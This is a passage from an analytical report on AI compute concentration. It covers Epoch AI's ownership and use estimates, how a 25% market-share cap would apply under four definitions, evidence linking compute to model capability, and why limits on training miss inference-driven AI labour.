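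Google's and Amazon's own chips were easier to attribute, since through 2025 Epoch AI could assign them all to the companies that designed them. That will stop working for Google's TPUs because Broadcom planned to start selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

Google owned a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, about 5 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026)). Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million, according to a trade article reposted on longform.social. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips.

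Epoch AI now estimates the five hyperscalers' combined share at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. An earlier version of the estimate was about two thirds, up from about 60%. The revision hardly changes the picture of the industry, but one of that size could put a company over a legal limit even if it had bought no new chips.

### How Epoch AI estimates use

There is no single source for how much compute AI developers use, so Epoch AI uses a different method to estimate it for each of the five developers it covers. Its estimates for December 2025 range from fairly solid to largely guesswork.

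OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into 1.74 million H100-equivalents by assuming that OpenAI's chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling. The estimate is uncertain partly because of rounding and partly because there is a small chance that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending gives a close figure of 1.64 million. The two methods differ more for 2024, with about 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

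The main evidence for Anthropic's compute is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI multiplies this by about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt and gets 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Because OpenAI competes with Anthropic and may not be neutral, Epoch AI widens the range around this estimate. But the figure fits what is known about Anthropic's largest site, an Amazon campus in Indiana with about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

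**Google DeepMind.** Epoch AI estimates that about 69% of Google's chips, or 3.42 million H100-equivalents, were running. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's AI compute went to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind used 57% of the rest:

DeepMind's fraction = 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

That gives about 1.58 million H100-equivalents. Both guesses have wide ranges, 20% to 61% for the cloud half and 40% to 81% for the other. Google's own figure is also ambiguous, because its finance chief didn't make clear whether "half" meant electricity, money or computing speed.

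Meta's AI laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, shares the company's chips with the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI assumes that the laboratory gets about half, with a range of 33% to 80%, and calls this estimate "vibe-sy". It then adds a small amount of rented compute to the laboratory's share.

**SpaceXAI**, formerly xAI, is the easiest developer to estimate because most of its chips are in two large data centres that its parent company, SpaceX, has described publicly. Epoch AI's announcement puts SpaceXAI's compute at 615,000 H100-equivalents, while the model in Epoch AI's documentation gives 635,000.

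Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, on chips that the developers may not control. Epoch AI counts these chips for Anthropic, which pays for them, but probably not for OpenAI, which doesn't pay for them. They make up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total. Including Microsoft's could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, to about 2.2 million. Following the two companies' accounts is reasonable for a research estimate, but a law would need one rule for both, or companies could lower their shares by rewriting their contracts.

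### A 25% cap under four definitions

Epoch AI's announcement gives the medians and 90% intervals in the table, in thousands of H100-equivalents. The other columns are calculated from these figures. The range for each developer's share of the five developers' combined compute uses the ends of that developer's interval and the medians of the other four, so it somewhat understates the uncertainty. The last column divides each median by 16 million and by 12 million, the two estimates of the compute that was running worldwide.

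| Developer | Median, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of the five | Range of that share | Share of the world's running compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28% | 22–33% | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 26% | 18–36% | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19% | 15–26% | 7–10% |
| Meta | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16% | 11–24% | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 10% | 9–11% | 4–5% |

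The Herfindahl index among the five developers is about 2,200, well above the 1,800 threshold in the American merger guidelines. But together they used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI estimates was probably less than half of the world's running compute.

Suppose a law had set a 25% cap at the end of 2025. Lawmakers could use a fourth definition, which counts all the compute that a parent company uses itself, including for search and advertising, but excludes what it rents to others. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Google's total would then be about 2.3 million H100-equivalents and Meta's about 1.8 million.

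| What the law counts | Largest shares | Over 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of all AI chips | Google 25%, Microsoft 17% | Google is at the limit |
| Use of all running AI compute | OpenAI 11–15%, Google DeepMind 10–13% | Nobody |
| Use by the five leading laboratories | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26% | OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Use by the same five, with all of Google's and Meta's own use | Google 30%, Meta 24%, OpenAI 23% | Google |

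OpenAI is therefore over the limit under one definition and under it in the other three. None of these differences comes from measurement error.

The estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the compute Google owned is 4.25 to 5.85 million H100-equivalents. If everyone else owned 15 million, Google's share was between 22% and 28%, so a regulator could not tell whether Google had exceeded the legal cap. Counting only running chips doesn't solve this, because those estimates vary too. In May, Epoch AI put Google's running chips at about 4 million H100-equivalents, or 25% of a total of 16 million. The September model's estimate of 3.42 million would be 21% of the same total.

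Three of the five laboratories, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have ranges that cross the 25% line. The result is clearest for use of all the world's running compute. DeepMind would have had 21% of that total even if its compute was at the top of its interval and only 12 million H100-equivalents were running.

A developer's share also depends on which other developers are included in the total. DeepMind's share would fall to 25% if the regulator found about 205,000 more H100-equivalents in frontier use at other companies, and OpenAI's would fall to 25% if it found about 845,000 more. That could easily happen, since Epoch AI does not know how much compute Microsoft and Amazon use for their own advanced models, and the five developers in the total include no Chinese company. Companies near the cap would have a strong interest in persuading the regulator to define frontier AI broadly.

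If a cap applied to research compute, the ranking of the top two companies might reverse. OpenAI used about half of its compute, roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents, for research and training. Epoch AI considers it quite plausible that DeepMind used more, because Google's own chips are cheaper than rented Nvidia ones.

Leases could also change the result quickly, without anyone building or buying a chip. If Anthropic had already been renting Colossus 1 in December 2025, its share of the five would have been about 24% instead of 19%, close to the cap, and SpaceXAI's would have been between 5% and 6%.

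Estimates like these are good enough to show which companies a regulator should audit, but they could support a penalty only against a company far above the limit. For instance, if the regulator had to use the bottom of each range in the table, it could act against OpenAI under a 20% cap but against none of the five companies under a 25% cap.

### What has changed in 2026

Epoch AI's complete figures for owners and users stop at the end of 2025. More recent evidence on individual companies suggests that the shares have changed, but it is not enough to recalculate them.

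Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPUs equal to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is about 40% of all the compute Google owned at the end of 2025. But analysts can no longer add all these chips to Google's total, because some may belong to other companies.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. So OpenAI's lead has probably narrowed since the end of 2025.

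SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at its two Colossus sites by mid-2026, and about 1.1 million of these remained available to its own lab. It also agreed to rent 110,000 chips, probably worth about 280,000 H100-equivalents, to Google from October. Google is the largest owner of AI compute, but measuring its share by ownership would leave out the chips it rents from SpaceX.

The leading developers' share of the world's compute may also grow. In May, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for 15% to 20% of running compute at the end of 2025. It calculated that if they started at 20% and grew a third faster than the rest of the industry, they would have about 80% within five years. At the same relative pace, a company with 12.5% at the end of 2025 would reach 25% around May 2028.

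The industry analyst Dylan Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, expects an even faster change. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can earn more from each chip than others can, so they will outbid them. If he is right, a cap on use of the world's compute, which would have affected nobody in 2025, could become the most important of the four versions within a few years. But both forecasts depend on rapid growth continuing, and Epoch AI doubts that investment can keep rising at this pace unless AI speeds up the whole economy.

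### What compulsory reporting would add

The ranges are narrower where companies have disclosed more. The top of the 90% interval is 1.3 times the bottom for SpaceXAI, 1.7 times for OpenAI, 2.0 times for Anthropic, 2.5 times for Google DeepMind and 2.7 times for Meta. Google and Meta publish plenty of financial information, but they don't disclose how they divide their chips between their AI laboratories and the rest of the business.

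Dollar figures are a poor substitute for counts of chips. Forlini reported that Anthropic's prospectus included plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, but how many chips that money buys depends on their type, their price and when they arrive. In 2025 Anthropic's reported cloud bill was about 42% of OpenAI's, yet according to OpenAI's memo, Anthropic had about 75% as much power capacity. Both figures could be right if Anthropic had cheaper chips or added most of its chips late in the year.

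A useful report would list chips by model, owner, the date they started running, and the company using them on the reporting date. If the five hyperscalers filed such reports, a regulator would have direct counts for about 71% of the world's AI compute. The reports would also show most of the compute OpenAI and Anthropic use, since they rent much of it from hyperscalers.

The regulator would still need to know the remainder of the worldwide total. Reports from chip designers could supply most of it, because five of them (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of AI compute, and only Huawei is outside the United States. Chinese companies own so little of the total that errors in estimating their compute would not matter much for a cap on an American company. For example, if the regulator estimated their compute at half the true amount, Google's share would be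 off by about one percentage point.

All the reports would have to refer to the same day, because the world's AI computing capacity is growing so quickly. It has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or about 80% every six months, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If a regulator divided a company's current holdings by a world total from six months earlier, a true share of 14% would look like 25%. Growth has slowed a little, but not enough to remove the problem. The compute sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*).

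Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, makes the simpler request that companies publish how much compute they used to train each model, which they already know and could release almost immediately. This would help outsiders follow the size of training runs, but it would not reveal a company's share of compute, because most of its chips may be running experiments or serving customers.

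Reporting also could not settle which of Google's chips belong to Google DeepMind. Google uses Gemini models to write answers in its search engine, and it could classify that work as either frontier AI or ordinary search. If a cap applied only to the laboratory, Google could lower the laboratory's share by classifying the work as search. Counting all the compute the parent company uses would prevent this, but Meta would then have to count the chips it uses to select Instagram posts towards a limit meant for advanced AI.

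## Does a larger share of compute bring a larger share of capability?

A cap on compute can prevent a decisive lead only if the companies with the most compute tend to build the most capable AI. Over the past few years, growth in compute has produced most of the improvement in the best models. Differences in compute explain much less about which leading company is ahead at a given moment, because these companies differ by at most a factor of three in compute and by more in other ways.

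### What a doubling of compute buys

Researchers describe the link between compute and performance with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use the following formula, where *C* is training compute in FLOP:

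loss = 1.7 + 1,070 ÷ *C*^0.155

The loss can't fall below 1.7, because nobody can predict perfectly what people will write. More compute reduces only the second part. Doubling *C* divides that part by 2^0.155, or about 1.11, so it falls by 10%. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the total loss would fall from 1.843 to 1.828. Halving the second part takes about 90 times as much compute.

Such small gains can matter a lot in a long task. Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong, and a single mistake ruins the task. It will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time. If the error rate falls by a tenth, to 0.9%, the success rate rises to 40%, and if the error rate halves, it rises to 61%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning to derive a general rule that the length of task a model can finish at a given success rate is roughly inversely proportional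 to its error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. Real AI systems can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so the rule is only a rough guide.

### Why the leader can stay ahead

Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so developers get more from each dollar every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of this. The "access effect" is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of capability. For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that every developer can build a better model for the same money. The biggest spenders were already at the frontier, so they reach new levels first.

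How much a compute advantage matters depends on the task. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, after which extra compute helped little and smaller developers could catch up. If a new ability appears suddenly above some level of compute, the largest developers may have it to themselves for a while. In a contest such as financial trading or a lawsuit, a slight edge over the opponent can be enough to win.

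Pilz and colleagues first assume that each developer's spending stays constant and that all developers have the same algorithms. But they acknowledge that the largest companies have increased their spending faster than others and may keep some discoveries secret, both of which widen the gap.

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how far behind a smaller developer would be. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much compute as a follower, and each one's "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a factor of *g* every year. The follower will reach the leader's present level after

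delay in years = ln *R* ÷ ln *g*

Gundlach and colleagues use historical growth rates of 5 times a year for the compute in the largest training runs and 2.8 times a year for algorithms, which multiply to give *g* = 14. A developer with half the leader's compute would then be about three months behind, and one with a tenth would be about ten months behind. Under a 20% cap, a rival with 1% of the world's compute could be nearly 14 months behind the leader, if it used its compute equally well.

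### Do smaller developers catch up?

Gundlach and colleagues predict that the capability gap between the leading AI developer and the others will eventually close, even if the leader's spending keeps growing faster than everyone else's. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The second developer pulls ahead at first, but each doubling of its compute removes a tenth of its remaining error, so later doublings help less. With their figures, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to about 0.09 after ten, when the second developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the first.

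Their evidence from real models is mixed. They compared the best models overall with the best ones that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens (pieces of text) to use, and found that scores on a common test had converged remarkably. But when they compared models by size, the gap seemed constant or growing. They are also unsure whether their argument applies to models that learn by trial and error, because the argument assumes that models are approaching a fixed goal, the imitation of human text.

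The follow-up by Fogelson and colleagues, from the same research group, shows that the prediction depends on how capability is measured. The gap must eventually close if the score has a maximum, such as 100% on a test. Without a maximum, it closes only if the score grows extremely slowly with compute, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

Their example is two software engineers who use AI. One checks the code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. As models approach 100% accuracy on such short tasks, this engineer will see less difference between cheap and expensive ones. The other wants to give AI longer and longer projects, and will keep benefiting from the largest model.

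A budget smartphone can beat the world chess champion, so a larger computer offers no practical advantage against people, though it may still help against another chess program. Fogelson and colleagues note that where only rank matters, the reward can always go to the model with the most compute, however small its advantage.

Fears about a decisive lead are largely about contests of this kind, such as hacking against defence or one army's plans against another's, so convergence on ordinary tests is only weakly reassuring. Some other dangers arise once AI reaches a certain level of capability, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. The catch-up argument implies that more people will eventually have that capability. Even when a gap is certain to close, it usually widens first, and a company could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

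### Compute, algorithms and know-how

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measured how much compute contributed to the performance of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It compared their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and used a regression to divide the differences among four causes: training compute, technical progress shared by the whole field, know-how specific to one company, and everything specific to one model.

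Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across all the models and 45% among ten major developers. Company know-how accounted for 14% to 34%, depending on the models included, and shared progress accounted for no more than 10%.

Compute mattered much more for the best models, accounting for 77% of the top model's performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end. Between those two models, training compute grew about 5,000-fold, while shared progress made each unit of compute only 7.5 times as effective.

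In the regression, a model that scores 50% would be expected to score about 56% with twice the compute and 69% with ten times as much. But companies differ greatly in how much capability they get from the same amount of compute. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's about 2.3 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for developer and release date, models near the top of the efficiency range got 41 times as much from their compute as those near the bottom. On a mathematics test, they got 186 times as much, perhaps because some developers had trained specifically for mathematics.

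The 88% figure depends on an outside estimate that OpenAI used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train GPT-4.5, the top model at the end of the period. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later SpaceXAI model and itself an unusually large project. GPT-4.5 also appears inefficient by OpenAI's standards in the regression, as one would expect if the estimate were too high. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from that source, and compute was still the main cause of progress at the frontier. The general finding is therefore more reliable than the exact percentage.

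A bigger limitation is that the study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In April 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, began to rise almost twice as fast as before. Epoch AI says this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. When Mertens and colleagues included ten reasoning models, compute remained the largest factor at the frontier, but by a smaller margin.

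Better algorithms also substitute for compute less fully than they appear to. An earlier study estimated that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of that gain by removing individual innovations from a small model. Together, those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

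Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer, the design behind today's main language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, they could account for a roughly 3,400-fold gain. Most of it came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help more at larger scales.

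These experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than commercial models have, so applying the results to commercial models is a long extrapolation. If the extrapolation holds, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* is too optimistic about small developers, because it assumes that a new algorithm helps a $1,000 training run as much as a huge one. Fogelson and colleagues answer that a larger benefit to huge runs is equivalent to faster growth in the leader's compute, which would not stop the gap from closing on measures with a maximum.

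### The leading developers in 2026

Comparing the leading companies is a more direct test, though a small one. At the end of 2025, four American developers ranked in the same order by capability as by Epoch AI's estimates of their compute. OpenAI had the most compute, and its GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google DeepMind came next with 153.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, followed by Anthropic with 149.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the four and scored 147.1 with Grok 4, though that model was five months old. The match may be partly luck, because the scores and the compute estimates have wide, overlapping ranges.

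The table adds models from the first half of 2026 and the ranking that Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, published in September. The compute estimates are for December 2025, so the columns refer to three different dates. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American developers.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Leading model, first half of 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Artificial Analysis rank, September 2026 |
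|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 3 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 4 |
| Alibaba | No estimate | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | Below 7 |
| Z.ai | No estimate | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 6 |
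| Moonshot | No estimate | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | No estimate | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | Below 7 |

Nobody can convert these scores into shares of capability, because the index has no meaningful zero. A score of 161 does not mean a model is 8% more capable than one that scores 149. The index is most useful for ranking models and tracking progress over time.

By June 2026, Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI, and another table from Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic was adding compute faster than OpenAI and had begun renting the Colossus 1 data centre, so its growing share of compute may have helped it catch up. Better models may also have brought in the revenue to pay for more compute, which probably explains some of the correlation between compute and capability.

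Google was tied for first place with OpenAI and Anthropic until late April, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). By September it was seventh, behind two Chinese companies, although it owned more AI compute than any other company. It fell partly because it had not yet released its Gemini 4 models. Rankings can change with any model release, while shares of compute usually change more gradually.

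How the companies compare also depends on the test. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which asks AI systems to do professional tax work, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts. Meta's Muse Wonder passed 6%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 4.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 3.2%. These differences are much larger than a general index would show, and the companies' ranking does not match their ranking by compute at the end of 2025.

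Individual training runs fit the scaling laws even less closely. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about eight times as much as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out eight and a half months after GPT-5 and matched its score with about 10²⁵ FLOP, a seventh as much. Epoch AI calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but an error by a factor of two or three would not reverse either comparison.

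Leads have also become shorter. GPT-4 had the highest score on the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

### Open models and distillation

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they had trailed by about four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found in October that the gap was six to seven months in hacking and other cyber capabilities, which matter more for a decisive lead. Companies also use their newest models internally before release, so open models may be further behind the best existing systems.

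Many of the strongest open models come from China, whose companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They can also rent chips abroad, so they may use a larger share than they own. Even so, several Chinese developers have stayed only months behind American companies that have far more compute. This is some of the best evidence that a developer with a small share of compute can still build models nearly as capable as the leading ones.

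A developer can catch up with less compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It does not have to repeat all the experiments that taught the first developer how to build such a model, and its own training total does not include the compute those experiments used.

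The AI Futures Project expects that slower progress in the United States would slow Chinese companies too, partly because they would have weaker US models to distil. The study by Mertens and colleagues can't show how large this effect is, because it counts learning from a "teacher" model as part of a company's know-how.

Distillation reduces the advantage of having more compute only while the leader lets outsiders use its best model. A company that wanted to hold a decisive lead could keep that model in-house, and its rivals would have to make the same advances themselves. Rivals may therefore take longer to catch up than they have in the past if a company gains the kind of lead that a share cap is meant to prevent.

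A lag of a few months can also matter commercially. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Price, trust and access to foreign customers could all contribute to that difference, but it shows that companies whose models score almost equally on tests can still earn very different amounts.

### What a cap would change

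The size of the differences in compute reconciles these findings. OpenAI had about 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. If their training runs differed by the same factor, the regression by Mertens and colleagues implies that OpenAI's advantage would raise a test score of 50% to about 59%. A 41-fold difference in efficiency, the gap between a company's better and worse models, would raise it to 78%. Good technical choices can therefore easily outweigh the current differences in compute among the leading companies, but not the 5,000-fold growth in the largest training runs.

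A cap that slightly changed today's shares would have almost no effect on capability. OpenAI used about 28% of the five leading laboratories' compute. If a 25% cap made it cut its training compute in proportion, a model that would have scored 50% might score 49%. The cap would matter more if it stopped one company from getting 10 or 100 times as much compute as its nearest rival. By the same calculation, 10 times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to 69%, and 100 times as much would raise it to 83%.

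All these estimates come from a period when people did most AI research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a later period. It assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, but also that research becomes ten times as fast, for the same compute, once AI goes from being able to automate programming to surpassing the best human experts in every scientific field. On those assumptions, a developer with the less capable AI would need 100 times as much research compute to progress as fast as one with the more capable AI, so equal shares of compute would no longer keep the two close.

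*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives one reason compute might remain a limit. If the algorithms that AI discovers work well only in very large training runs, as many past improvements did, the leader would have to wait for more chips before using them. A share cap could then slow the leader down even after AI had taken over the research.

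## Do limits on training miss the power that comes from running AI?

Limits on training miss the power a company gains by letting a finished model think for longer or by running more copies of it. Most existing thresholds and proposed ceilings count only training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU's AI Act, a revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging rules for frontier AI, and found that none of them attaches any duty to inference.

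### More thinking from the same model

A model can work through a problem in many written steps, or attempt it many times and pick the best answer. Either method uses more inference compute and often gives a better result. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing this gain with the gain from a bigger training run:

effective training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference compute)^0.7

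A developer could train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU threshold and the most that two draft treaties would allow. If the developer then runs the model with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the formula gives about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above California's threshold of 10²⁶. The formula's exponent is uncertain. The research Ord cites implies anything from 0.5 to 1, which would put the result between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP.

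The gains from extra inference compute are largest where someone can check the answer objectively, as in some mathematics and programming. They also have a limit, and Ord thinks a model like GPT-4 could not have made good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. But developers have been raising that limit, and OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of an AI system's performance. Ord points out a difficulty with doing this in law. A training threshold applies to a model, whereas a threshold that included inference would also depend on how someone used it. The same model might be exempt when answering a quick question and regulated when working on a hard one for a week. Ord suggests a lower training threshold for models that can benefit from a lot of inference,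 but concedes that this would complicate the rule.

Thinking for longer also takes chips away from other copies of the model. If every copy uses 100 times as much compute, a company can run only 1% as many. Each copy would then perform like a model trained with about 25 times the compute, according to Ord's formula. A company can therefore use the same chips for many ordinary AI workers or a few very good ones. A limit on the number of copies would miss part of what the chips can do, but a limit on total inference compute would cover both uses.

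### From chips to workers

A rough formula converts a company's chips into an AI workforce:

workers = chips × tokens per chip per day ÷ tokens one worker needs per day

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates each of these quantities for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI then had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models. Epoch AI estimated their output both from chip speed and from the number of messages ChatGPT sends, and settled on about 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 40 million per chip.

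The hardest step is deciding how many tokens equal a day's work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But GPT-5 may need more tokens than that to do the same work. On programming tasks that take a person an hour, it typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

| How a day's work is measured | Tokens per worker per day | Workers per chip | Workers on 480,000 chips |
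|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 165 | 79 million |
| Programming tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 49 | 24 million |
| Programming tasks, high token use | 8 million | 5 | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI combined the two approaches, allowing for uncertainty in every step, and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, or about 15 per chip. The 90% interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million. These figures apply only to tasks GPT-5 could do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees.

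Despite the uncertainty, the estimated workforce grows in proportion to the number of chips. If OpenAI had doubled its inference fleet to 960,000 H100-equivalents, the median estimate would have been 14 million workers. This expansion would have involved no training, so it wouldn't have counted against a training cap. OpenAI could also have doubled the workforce by halving the compute GPT-5 needs per token, which even a limit on chips wouldn't have covered.

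Customers would normally use most of this labour, but even a small share is a lot for one company. If OpenAI had kept 1% for itself, it would have had 70,000 AI workers by the median estimate and 4,000 at the bottom of the range. By comparison, all the leading AI laboratories together employed about 10,000 people.

Aguirre's speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second does cover inference. OpenAI's inference fleet performed about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ per second, so the company would have been slightly over the limit if all its copies of GPT-5 counted as one system. If each copy counted separately, the limit would not have restricted how many copies OpenAI could run.

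### What companies already do with AI labour

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents, copies of a model that could run code and message one another. They found the answer about 88 hours after the first agents started. People chose the problem, moved agents to it from other projects, and had findings from one group of agents passed to the others.

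The agents produced about 130 billion tokens. At GPT-5's rate, about 900 H100-equivalents could generate that many in 88 hours. The new model probably needed more compute per token, but even if it needed ten times as much, 9,000 H100-equivalents would have been enough. That is about 0.5% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

The cost was correspondingly small. OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost a customer $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes work alone would cost $6.5 million at that price.

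No cap on compute would stop one project of this size, but a cap could limit how many a company runs at once. Even on the tenfold assumption, OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have supported nearly 200 of them. Customers could not have bought the same labour at any price, because the agents ran on an unreleased model that was still in training and more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" roughly means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

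IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI did. Because Anthropic's own product rated its own contribution, the rapid rise is more informative than the exact percentage.

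METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

Much of this labour would not appear under "inference" in a company's accounts. In OpenAI's roughly even split between research and inference in 2025, inference meant serving users, and agents that helped researchers presumably counted as research. Anthropic leaned further towards research, spending less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July, according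 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

Running a model can also be a step in training the next one. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its developers took a model that chose moves by intuition and let it search thousands of possible continuations before each move, which made it stronger but much slower. After 25,000 games, they trained the model to predict the moves the search had chosen, so its intuition improved even without the search. Then they repeated the process. A language-model developer could do something similar with mathematical proofs or computer code, so a limit on the final training run would miss much of the compute behind the improvement.

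### Serving others and working for oneself

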